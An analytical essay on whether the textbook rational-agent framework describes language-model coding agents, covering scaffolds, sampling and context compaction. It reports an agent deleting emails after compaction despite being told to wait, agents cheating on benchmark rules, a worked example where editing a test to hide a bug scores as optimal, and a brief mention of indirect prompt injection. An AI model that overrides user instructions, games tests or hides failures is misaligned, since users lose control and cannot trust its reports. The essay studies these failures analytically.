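# Does the rational-agent framework fit language-model agents?

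## The textbook rational agent and the language-model agent

In artificial intelligence, a rational agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses the actions it can expect to be most successful by some standard. Textbooks apply the idea to chess programs, delivery robots and medical software. A language-model agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model (a program that continues the text it receives) runs in a loop with software that feeds it observations and carries out the actions it writes. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests are a familiar example.

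When a language-model agent books a flight or repairs a program, it may help to think of it as the textbook rational agent, which chooses whatever action scores best by some measure. Or that may only be how people describe behaviour that has a different cause. The answer matters because many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a capable system will maximize something. The textbook definition also combines several claims, some of which are much safer to accept than others.

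### Percepts, functions and programs

The standard account is *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the third edition (2010) of *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. More than 1,400 schools have used the book. Russell and Norvig changed a fair amount of the surrounding material for the fourth edition (2021) but kept the definition of a rational agent word for word.

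They define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving an environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. A person, for example, perceives with eyes and acts with hands. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files, sending packets and displaying output on a screen.

A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. The agent's next action can depend on that sequence and, the fourth edition adds, on built-in knowledge, but not on anything it has never perceived. A table listing the agent's action for every possible percept sequence would therefore describe its behaviour completely. The agent function is this table as an abstract object. The agent program is the concrete system that computes the function on a physical machine, and two quite different programs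 can compute the same function.

The book's running example is a world with two squares, A and B, each clean or dirty. A robotic vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, and nothing about the other one. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. Suppose it follows a simple rule: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise go to the other square. Its agent function begins like this:

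| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] | Suck |

The vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts, so its table needs 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵀ rows for a lifetime of T steps, or about 1.4 million for ten steps. Its program is three lines long. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the number of rows at no fewer than 10¹⁵⁰, compared with fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They see the central challenge of AI as finding smallish programs that produce the behaviour such a table would list.

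Some agents choose partly at random. Each row of the table then has to hold probabilities, and an observer would need to try each percept sequence many times to estimate them. The agent function in Helmert's University of Basel lecture course, *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), allows for this by mapping a sequence of observations to either an action or a probability distribution over actions. This matters more for language models than for vacuum cleaners, because language models normally pick their words by a weighted random draw.

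### What makes an agent rational

Judging whether an agent is any good requires a performance measure, which scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. It must score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own work, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

It is easy to choose the wrong performance measure. If the designer rewards the vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. A designer who wants a clean floor should instead reward the vacuum cleaner for how clean the floor is.

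Four things fix what is rational at a given moment:

- the performance measure
- the agent's prior knowledge of the environment
- the actions open to it
- its percept sequence to date

For every possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects an action "that is expected to maximize its performance measure", given those percepts and its built-in knowledge. Let M be the agent's score on that measure, e the percept sequence and k the built-in knowledge. An action a is rational if its expected score, E[M | e, k, a], is at least as high as that of any other available action, assuming the agent also acts rationally afterwards.

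The simple vacuum cleaner is rational under some conditions but not others. *Intelligent Agents* first assumes one point for each clean square at each time step, over 1,000 steps. The agent knows the layout but not where it will start or where the dirt is. Clean squares stay clean, and the sensors and suction work. Under those conditions the agent is rational, because no other agent has a higher expected score. If each move loses a point, the same agent does badly, because it keeps moving between the squares after the floor is clean.

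Suppose the agent starts in A with both squares dirty, and points are counted after each step. It sucks, moves right and sucks again, so both squares are clean from step 3 onwards and it scores 1,998, the most any agent could get. With the penalty, it loses 998 points for its moves and finishes with 1,000. An agent that did nothing after step 3 would finish with 1,997, but it would need a memory, since the percept "A, clean" carries no information about B. The original agent is the same with or without the penalty, so whether it is rational can't depend on the agent alone.

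Helmert varies both the performance measure and the environment. His vacuum cleaner is perfectly rational if it earns a point for each dirty room it cleans and only its own actions change the environment. It is no longer perfectly rational if it loses a point per step for each dirty room and one of the rooms can get dirty by itself.

Rationality is also different from omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a man on the Champs-Élysées who sees an old friend across an empty street and starts to cross. A cargo door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. His choice was rational, because rationality concerns expected performance and he had no way to expect the door. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking may also be unaware of an oncoming truck, but that choice is not rational, because crossing blind is risky and looking first is an action that raises expected performance.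 Similarly, a software agent that breaks a program because of a file it had no means of reading may have acted rationally, but the same mistake is harder to justify if the agent could have opened the file and didn't.

Even with the right measure, perfect rationality is usually impossible, because finding the best action takes more computation than any real machine can do. The realistic version is usually called bounded rationality, as in Helmert's lecture.

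The fourth edition is more explicit than the third about whose measure it is. Russell and Norvig write that machines, unlike people, have no preferences of their own, so the performance measure is, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or the users, who may write it down wrongly. According to the preface, earlier editions took the goal of AI to be systems that maximize an objective their designers supply, but the new one no longer assumes that the system knows the objective or that the objective is fixed. This is a real concession for a book organised around maximization, although the book keeps its definition of a rational agent.

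### A tool for analysis, and five designs

At the end of its first section, *Intelligent Agents* presents the idea of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but this wouldn't help anyone understand calculators. By this standard, showing that a language-model system can be called an agent achieves very little unless the description helps us understand the system.

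The chapter goes on to describe four basic kinds of agent program, plus a way to make any of them learn:

- A simple reflex agent acts on the current percept alone, as the vacuum cleaner does.
- A model-based reflex agent keeps track of what it can't currently see, using knowledge of how the world changes and how those changes show up in its percepts.
- A goal-based agent also holds a description of desirable situations and picks actions that it predicts will bring them about.
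- A utility-based agent has a utility function, which gives preferred outcomes higher numbers, and picks the action with the highest expected utility.
- A learning agent modifies its own components in response to feedback on how it is doing against a fixed standard.

Only the utility-based design needs an internal utility function. The reflex vacuum cleaner is rational under the first measure even though, as Russell and Norvig put it, it "has no idea what its utility function is". They also hold that any rational agent must behave *as if* it had a utility function and were trying to maximize its expected value. The two statements are compatible because a system can behave exactly as a maximizer would without computing a maximum. Finding no utility function in a language model's code therefore would not settle whether the rational-agent framework fits it.

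### How a language-model agent works

The model at the centre is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers give the model enormous amounts of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts the next token, and each error leads to a slight adjustment of the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the scale of pre-training at billions or trillions of examples, weeks or months of running time, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

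DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used a variant of this task, training a model to predict tokens further ahead as well as the next one, then discarding the extra components. But according to *What Happens During Model Pre-Training*, a guide by the vendor AfterQuery, most developers have not publicly adopted this approach, and plain next-token prediction remains the default.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. To turn it into one, developers post-train it, first on chosen examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two main forms of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward depends on which outputs people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it depends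 on whether the output is correct, which suits mathematics and programming. Developers still broadly follow this recipe for frontier models. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2026 model, credits the company's work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Many of the resulting models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

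Most of what the textbook calls learning happens during training, when rewards shape the model's weights. The model is largely fixed by the time anyone uses it. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained this way has goals of its own.

A model alone only produces text. The software that lets it act is called the scaffold, and it consists of prompts, memory, tools and the loop that repeatedly calls the model. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the scaffold (which he calls the "harness") of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in unusual detail.

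Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The scaffold builds a prompt containing the request and everything else the model will receive on this call. The prompt starts with standing instructions from the company and the developer, often called the system prompt, and descriptions of the available tools, such as those for running shell commands, updating a plan or searching the web. The scaffold then adds a note on which folders the agent may write to, a note on the folder it is working in, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role that sets how much weight it should have, with system messages given the most, followed by the developer's and then the user's.

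The model responds with tokens that form either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In Bolin's example, the model first calls the shell with a command that prints the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the call and its output to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model makes no further tool call and instead writes a message to the user, for instance that it has added the diagram. If the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, the loop starts again with the entire history in the prompt.

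Codex resends that history to keep every request self-contained. The scaffold maintains the running record that the model works from and includes it in the prompt. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of input and output tokens combined for a single call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Bolin explains that when a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. The model then works from a digest of what the agent has perceived. The textbook's agent programs face the same constraint, since they too receive only the current percept and must store whatever else they need.

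We should therefore compare the textbook agent with the model and scaffold together. A different system prompt or set of tools gives the same weights a different agent function.

Policy documents tend to define agents in terms of goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as designed to pursue goals, which users often state in ordinary language. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concentrates on systems that plan and act autonomously to accomplish complex goals, and lists their capabilities as perception, planning, memory and execution. The textbook's definition of an agent requires neither goals nor plans, so even a three-line reflex rule qualifies. But to be *rational*, an agent must choose what is expected to maximize a measure, which is a much stronger condition than working towards a goal. Even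 if Codex is an agent by the policy documents' definitions, it may not be a rational one.

### Three claims in one definition

"The framework fits" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The weakest claim, the mapping claim, is that one can describe the system as a map from percepts to actions. This is true of the calculator. Deciding what counts as a percept or an action for a language-model agent takes some care, but it's hard to imagine behaviour that would refute the claim outright.

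The scoring claim adds that someone can specify a performance measure and score the system by it. For a coding agent, this might be the share of a project's tests that pass after its changes. The claim is true of many systems, and it is useful because nobody could compare agents without such a measure. But it is as much about the people doing the scoring as about the agent. The vacuum cleaner earned 1,998 points or 1,000 depending on a choice by its designer that had no effect on its behaviour.

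The maximizing claim, that the system's behaviour is well explained as maximizing some particular measure, is the substantive one. A good explanation should let an observer predict what the system will do when circumstances change. Consistency with past behaviour is not enough, because anyone can invent a measure afterwards that gives full marks to whatever the system did, and such a measure is useless for prediction.

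*Intelligent Agents* uses the female sphex wasp to make a point about learning, but the example also shows how describing behaviour as maximization can go wrong. The wasp digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar, drags it to the entrance, goes in to check the burrow, then drags the caterpillar inside as food for her young. This looks like intelligent provisioning. But if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will repeat this dozens of times if the caterpillar keeps being moved. The description "she is maximizing the food supply of her offspring" fit her undisturbed behaviour but failed at the first small intervention.

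The book applies a similar standard to whether an automated taxi should treat another vehicle as an agent or as an object obeying the laws of physics. The test is whether the vehicle's behaviour is "best described as maximizing a performance measure" whose value depends on what the taxi does. "Best" implies a comparison with other descriptions, and for a language-model agent, other descriptions are also plausible. It might be imitating how people in its training data handled similar tasks, or following habits that training rewarded, without pursuing any particular result.

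All of these accounts predict that the agent will often succeed on familiar work, so a high test score doesn't show which is right. It is more informative to see what the agent does when its usual route is blocked and whether its choices stay consistent across situations. An agent that does badly by its designers' measure may be maximizing a different one, or it may have no stable measure at all, and a designer would want to know which before trying to fix it.

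## Describing a language-model agent as a map from percepts to actions

The mapping claim is the weakest of the three, and the quickest way to test it is to try writing the map down. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the software inside the company's coding agent, Claude Code, includes a session short enough to map. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in the source file auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads auth.ts and the test file, edits auth.ts, runs the tests again, and tells the user that all three now pass.

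An analyst has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins before filling in a table. The textbook leaves that choice open, and there are at least three sensible answers for a language-model agent.

### Where the agent ends

By "the agent", most people mean the model and scaffold together. The environment is then the user, the files and the machine that runs the commands. Anthropic counts a turn as one response from the model plus the execution of any tools it requests.

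| Turn | New percept | Internal state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's request | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, the request | Run the tests |
| 2 | Three failures | The above, plus the first command and its output | Read auth.ts and the test file |
| 3 | Contents of both files | The above, plus both files | Edit auth.ts, then run the tests |
| 4 | Edit made; all three tests pass | The above, plus the edit and the new output | Report success and stop |

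This works well, though turn 3 is a little awkward because the model requests the edit and the second test run in the same response, before learning whether the edit succeeded. If each tool call is an action, the session has five actions and a closing message. If an action is everything the model writes in one response, as in *Agent Lightning* (2025), a framework for training agents, the session has four.

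Now move the scaffold into the environment and keep only the model. Each token is an action, and the first turn alone takes several steps. In simplified form, with "npm test" as the command that runs the tests:

| Step | Percept | Internal state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of turn 1 | Instructions, tool descriptions, request | None | A token that opens a tool call |
| Next token | The same text plus that token | None | "npm" |
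| Next token | The same text plus "npm" | None | "test" |
| Start of turn 2 | All earlier text plus the three failures | None | A token that opens the next call |

The bare model carries only the text from one step to the next, and most of the tokens it outputs don't change any files. *CAPO* (2026), a method for training agents, therefore advances the environment once per complete action, not once per token. The percepts also vary in size, since the input grows by one token at a time within a response but by a whole block of text when a tool's output arrives (*Turn-PPO*, 2025).

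The token table and the turn table agree with each other. Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the probability of a complete response *a*, given the history *h*, as a product over its L tokens:

π(a | h) = π(a₁ | h) × π(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × π(a_L | h, a₁, …, a_{L−1})

Here π is the policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. If the three tokens of the test command have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the agent runs the tests with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Ren and colleagues prove that any complete session has the same probability and task score under both descriptions.

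They also have some evidence that the turn is the more natural unit. They trained a search agent alongside a critic, a network that estimates at each token how well the session will turn out. Across 2,048 sessions, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5% of the variation in the critic's estimates within a session. This result comes from one training run and concerns the critic, not the agent, but it fits the intuition that a session's prospects change mostly when a tool returns something.

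The widest boundary takes in sub-agents. A coding agent can hand part of a task to another copy of the loop with its own prompt. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a sub-agent starts a fresh conversation, sees none of the parent's earlier turns, and passes back only its final response. Suppose the main agent delegates the diagnosis:

| Turn | New percept | Internal state | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
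| 1 | The user's request | Main record | Run the tests |
| 2 | Three failures | Main record; sub-agent's record, which opens with an instruction to find the cause | Sub-agent reads auth.ts and the test file |
| 3 | Contents of both files | Sub-agent's record holds the files; main record holds only its report | Main agent edits auth.ts, then runs the tests |
| 4 | Edit made; all three tests pass | Main record with the new output | Report success and stop |

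From outside, this looks almost the same as the original session, but the main agent has never read the files. Its action was to start a sub-agent, and its percept was the report it received. Both are internal events if we treat the whole system as the agent.

If a sub-agent misreads a file and the main agent makes a bad edit based on its report, whether the edit was rational can depend on whether we treat the whole system or only the main agent as the agent. The textbook judges an action by what the agent has perceived. The edit could therefore be irrational for the whole system, which had perceived the correct information and failed to use it, but perfectly rational for the main agent, which had only the sub-agent's report.

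Treating the two as separate agents also requires a different mathematical model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, notes that the usual single-agent model is not enough when several agents interact. The replacement is a Markov game, in which the agents' joint actions change the environment and each agent has its own reward.

### Sampling turns the function into a policy

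So far each row has contained one action, but models normally draw their tokens at random. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A lower temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token. Suppose that in turn 1 the coding agent has three options, that a single token distinguishes them, and that the model scores those tokens 2, 1 and 0:

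| Action in turn 1 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 66.5% | 86.7% |
| Read auth.ts | 24.5% | 11.7% |
| List the project's files | 9.0% | 1.6% |

Acting at random may sound foolish, but a footnote in *Intelligent Agents* remarks that it can be very intelligent.

That remark applies to at least one coding agent. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open-weight models in two scaffolds on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 runs in total. In a minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. The weights, scaffold and tasks were the same, so the difference came from the temperature setting. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at temperatures 0.2 and 0.

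Actions still vary at temperature 0, even though the software always picks the highest-scoring token and each row should therefore go back to having one action. DeepSWE-preview's ten success rates at temperature 0 ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, servers process requests in batches whose size varies with how busy the server is, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic.

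In the textbook, an agent's action can't depend on anything the agent hasn't perceived, but here it depends on how many other people were using the same server. The usual remedy is to treat the server's load as another source of randomness, though engineers can also remove its effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode of SGLang, a program for running language models, that makes outputs repeatable at an average slowdown of about 34%. Users can attach a seed to each request, which fixes the random draws even at temperatures above 0. The policy is then a function again, with the seed as an extra input.

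Randomness also means that the table needs a row for each history of percepts *and* actions. An observer who knows a deterministic agent's function can work out its past actions from its percepts, but this isn't possible with a random agent. Suppose the coding agent might edit either of two lines in auth.ts, and either edit produces the same confirmation message. Its percepts are the same in both cases, but its next move should depend on which line it changed. The histories that Ren and colleagues use contain both percepts and actions.

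### Actions depend on memory

The textbook agent can draw on its whole percept sequence. In a long session, a language-model agent has only a compacted record of its percepts, usually a summary that the model wrote, which omits some details.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context Compaction Theory* why developers accept the loss. The scaffold often keeps the full transcript in storage, but returning to it on every query would be expensive. They calculate that having Claude Fable 5 write a 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13, and that generating it would take about 26 minutes. So the agent works from the latest summary, and the next compaction summarizes that. The model no longer receives what a summary leaves out, unless the agent happens to come across it again.

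The action therefore depends on a memory, *m*, which depends on the history. As the model samples the summary like any other text, the memory is random too:

P(a | h) = Σₘ P(m | h) × π(a | m)

The agent can still be described as a map from histories to action probabilities. But if two histories, however different, produce the same memory, the agent will behave the same way from then on. Suppose the user had added "don't change the test file", and the scaffold compacted the record after turn 2 to "three tests fail; make them pass". The agent would then act as if the user had never given that instruction.

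Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something very similar in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a message told it to continue but did not authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

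The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25, compared with 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so its absence explains much of the behaviour but not all of it. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary also recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

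An observer with only the full transcript would see an agent that follows an instruction for 100,000 tokens and then disobeys it. The summary suggests that in most cases this happens because the instruction is no longer in the agent's context.

Stronger models lose instructions as well. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, stated once in the opening message. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summarizing prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The lost rules can't explain why some agents started cheating, though, because the cheating began before the first summary.

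Losing the rules did little harm to the agents' scores. For the two models with context windows of about a million tokens, performance hardly changed when the scaffold compacted the context earlier and more often. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the files on disk, which an agent can reread to recover its progress. But rules about how to work usually exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6.2% of users' feature requirements and 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

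The notes an agent saves to disk also make the boundary between agent and environment unclear. If the files belong to the environment, the agent receives a new percept when it rereads them. If they count as the agent's memory, the user or another program can edit part of that memory.

### Prompts and reasoning text

A coding agent can get the rule "don't change the test file" in several ways. The user can type it into the request, which makes it look like a percept. The user can also put it in a project file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code inserts into every request, so that it works more like a line of the agent's program. Anthropic recommends the project file for lasting rules because compaction may lose early instructions. A developer could also train the model to leave test files alone, and the rule would then resemble what the textbook calls built-in knowledge.

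Researchers haven't agreed on where prompts belong. Ren and colleagues treat the task prompt as the first observation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) puts instructions in a separate space from observations, and *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) does much the same with goals.

The system prompt can be treated as a percept or as part of the agent's program. Both choices are workable, but they change what counts as one agent. If the prompt is a percept, a single agent's table of percepts and actions has rows for every possible prompt, and a test under one prompt samples only a few of those rows. If the prompt is part of the program, each new prompt creates a new agent, and tests of the old one may be little evidence about it. A report that "the agent" passed a safety test is therefore ambiguous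 unless it specifies which definition it uses.

The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, so nothing in the model determines which tokens count as percepts. Bolin explains that when a user changes Codex's permissions partway through a session, the scaffold adds a new message at the end of the prompt and leaves the old one in place. The model therefore receives a change to the agent's rules in the same way as it receives the output of a command.

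Text that arrives as a percept can also end up working as part of the agent's program. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or tool output and the agent follows them.

Reasoning text is hard to classify for a different reason. Each reasoning token is an action if the agent is the bare model, but an internal step toward an action if the agent includes the scaffold. The Codex scaffold also includes the reasoning in its next request to the model, so it becomes input that the environment didn't produce. It seems best described as memory.

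How much that memory matters depends on the model. Salle and colleagues removed earlier reasoning before each summary in tasks that involved reproducing machine-learning papers. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no worse without it. A description of the state that omits reasoning may therefore be adequate for one agent but badly wrong for another.

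### A control loop without a reward

Arunkumar and colleagues fit most of these pieces into one formal description. They place the agent in a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of acting step by step without seeing the full state of the environment. The agent system is a list of five things:

𝒜 = ⟨𝒮, 𝒪, ℳ, 𝒯, π⟩

The description of a language-model agent consists of the possible environment states, observations and memory contents, the available actions or tools, and the policy. The system goes through a cycle at each time step *t*. Turn 3 of the coding example illustrates each equation.

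1. **Perception: Oₜ = Φ(Sₜ).** The full state, Sₜ, includes every file on the machine and whatever the user has in mind. The agent observes only a part of it, Oₜ, which in turn 3 is the contents of the two files.
2. **Memory: Mₜ = μ(Mₜ₋₁, Oₜ, Zₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁).** The scaffold combines its old record with the new observation, the previous reasoning Zₜ₋₁, and the feedback Eₜ₋₁ from the last action. Compaction would be part of μ.
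3. **Reasoning: Zₜ ~ P_θ(Zₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ).** The model, with weights θ, samples a piece of reasoning, perhaps that auth.ts compares two dates the wrong way round.
4. **Action: Aₜ ~ π_θ(Aₜ | Zₜ, Mₜ).** The model samples an action in light of that reasoning and the memory, in this case the edit and the test run.

The environment then moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁ ← Env(Sₜ, Aₜ), and returns feedback. The memory update is slightly incomplete because it doesn't list the previous action, which an agent that acts randomly needs to remember. The action would have to enter memory through the reasoning or the feedback, though real scaffolds record it directly.

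Adding up over every possible piece of reasoning gives the map in its compact form:

P(Aₜ | Mₜ, Oₜ) = Σ_Z P_θ(Z | Mₜ, Oₜ) × π_θ(Aₜ | Z, Mₜ)

Neither the five-part list nor the equations contain a reward, which is unusual for a POMDP. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* gives the standard version, which has states, actions, transition probabilities, observations and a rule for generating them, plus a reward r(s, a) for taking action *a* in state *s* and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Without a reward, the version from Arunkumar and colleagues describes how an agent works but not what counts as doing well.

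As a result, any policy satisfies their equations. An agent that repairs auth.ts satisfies them, and so does one that deletes the tests or lists the same folder forever. No step in the cycle would use a reward, even if the environment had one that the survey didn't write down. Leaving reward out seems accurate for a coding agent at work, which receives test results and messages from its user but usually no score. Arunkumar and colleagues contrast such agents with ones built around narrowly defined reward functions.

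A reward does appear in Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of how developers train agents. They contrast two decision processes. In the older kind of training, based on preferences, the model receives one prompt, writes one response and gets one score, r(a), after which the episode ends. In agentic training, the model acts over many steps in an environment it sees only partly. The reward at each step is:

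- r_task when the agent completes the task
- r_sub(sₜ, aₜ) for progress along the way
- 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the weights to increase the expected discounted total reward, J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], with γ between 0 and 1. Suppose the coding agent earns 1 point when it finishes, with γ = 0.9 and the first turn counted as t = 0. Finishing on the fourth turn is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and finishing on the sixth about 0.59, so this reward favours speed even if nobody intended it to.

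Zhang and colleagues also divide the agent's outputs into text, which leaves the external state alone, and actions such as tool calls, which can change it. This division is convenient for training, but it is doubtful that it fits the coding agent's last turn. A user who reads that all three tests pass may release the program because of that message. If the user is part of the environment, the message has changed the external state.

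The two surveys disagree less than their formulas suggest, because one describes how an agent runs and the other how developers train it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* states that its formalization, including the reward, applies mainly to agents trained with reinforcement learning. Even in training, the policy need not observe the reward. In the set-up used by Ren and colleagues, a single reward arrives when the session ends, and it isn't part of the history on which the model bases its next token. The reward changes later behaviour by changing the model's weights.

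R in the formula therefore represents what the developers were trying to increase. The formula doesn't show whether the finished agent has the same goal, a different one such as passing tests or winning the user's approval, or no particular goal.

### What the map is good for

The mapping claim holds for language-model agents, but no behaviour could count against it, because the table can always be extended to fit. If one action per row is too few, the table can hold probabilities. If percepts aren't enough to fix those probabilities, it can include past actions, and if the context window overflows, it can include a memory. The whole table is also too large for anyone to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of just 1,000 tokens, compared with 10¹⁵⁰ rows for chess.

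Writing out the map is still useful because a *particular* map can be wrong. "At temperature 0 this agent always does the same thing" and "this agent acts on everything its user has told it" are both claims about a map, and both sound reasonable but fail for real agents. Writing out the map also forces an analyst to state the agent's boundary, its settings and the contents of its memory. Otherwise, two people can argue about an agent's goals while describing different agents. The map also makes controlled comparisons possible, since an analyst can hold the history fixed, change the summary or the temperature, and measure how the action probabilities change.

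The map doesn't help predict what an agent will do in a situation nobody has tested. Suppose the coding agent discovers that auth.ts is correct and the tests are wrong. The map has an entry for that situation, but the only way to find it is to run the agent. Predicting the action beforehand requires a theory of what the agent is trying to achieve or which habits it has learned.

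## What a language-model agent could be said to maximize

Suppose one test fails because of a bug in auth.ts. The coding agent can try to repair the code, which works 70% of the time. Or it can change the test's expected result, which always makes the test pass but leaves the bug in place.

Repairing the code has an expected score of 0.7 whether the measure is "the test passes" or "the bug is fixed". Editing the test has an expected score of 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. So an agent will edit the test if it maximizes the first measure, and will start by trying to repair the code if it maximizes the second.

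We can't read off the agent's measure by watching it, because another strategy is to attempt the repair, run the test, and edit the test only if the test still fails. The table assumes that there is only one repair attempt and that an unedited test passes exactly when the bug is gone. The last column gives 1 point for a repaired bug, 0 for a failure that the agent reports, and −1 for a bug that the agent hides by editing the test.

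| Strategy | "The test passes" | "The bug is fixed" | Fixed, with a penalty for hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the test straight away | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Try the repair, report the result | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Try the repair, edit the test if it fails | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Under both simple measures, it is optimal to try to repair the bug first and, if that fails, to cheat by editing the test. For an agent that cares only about fixing the bug, editing the test after a failed repair makes the outcome no worse. But it could harm the user, who may take the passing test as permission to release the program. Honest reporting is the better choice only when the measure penalizes hiding the bug.

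Anyone can score an agent's behavior by adding another column of scores. To say that the agent maximizes one of these scores, we need a reason to prefer that column to the others, and the fact that the agent mostly does good work doesn't give us one.

### Six candidate measures

When people say that a language model maximizes something, they usually have one of these in mind:

| Candidate | Who sets it | Does it score states of the environment? | Can the running agent consult it? |
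|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | The developer, by choosing the task and the text | No, it scores predictions of text | No |
| Reinforcement-learning reward | The developer, often through human raters or automatic checks | Sometimes | Normally no |
| The user's instruction | The user | Usually, but loosely | Yes, while it stays in the context |
| The developer's written specification | The company | Partly; much of it concerns conduct | Only if it is in the prompt, though training may instil it |
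| An evaluator's score | Whoever runs the test | Usually, for coding tasks | Usually no |
| A utility function inferred from behaviour | A researcher, afterwards | Depends on the form the researcher picks | No, it is a description of the agent |

Prediction loss is the worst fit among the candidate objectives. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A p of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a p of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. A model minimizes its expected loss by giving accurate probabilities, and the formula has no term for outcomes in the world, such as the state of a user's files. When the agent is working, there is no actual next token to compare its probabilities with, so there is no loss to minimize. Ordinary pre-training also gives the model no incentive to make the world more predictable, as people sometimes fear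 it might, because the model's output never changes the text it has to predict.

A reward can score the environment, as when training software runs the tests after a session, or it can score text, as when people compare two answers. Even a reward that scores the environment can treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. For example, a passing test is a means to working software, but if the developer rewards it directly, it becomes an end, and editing the test is then the best available action.

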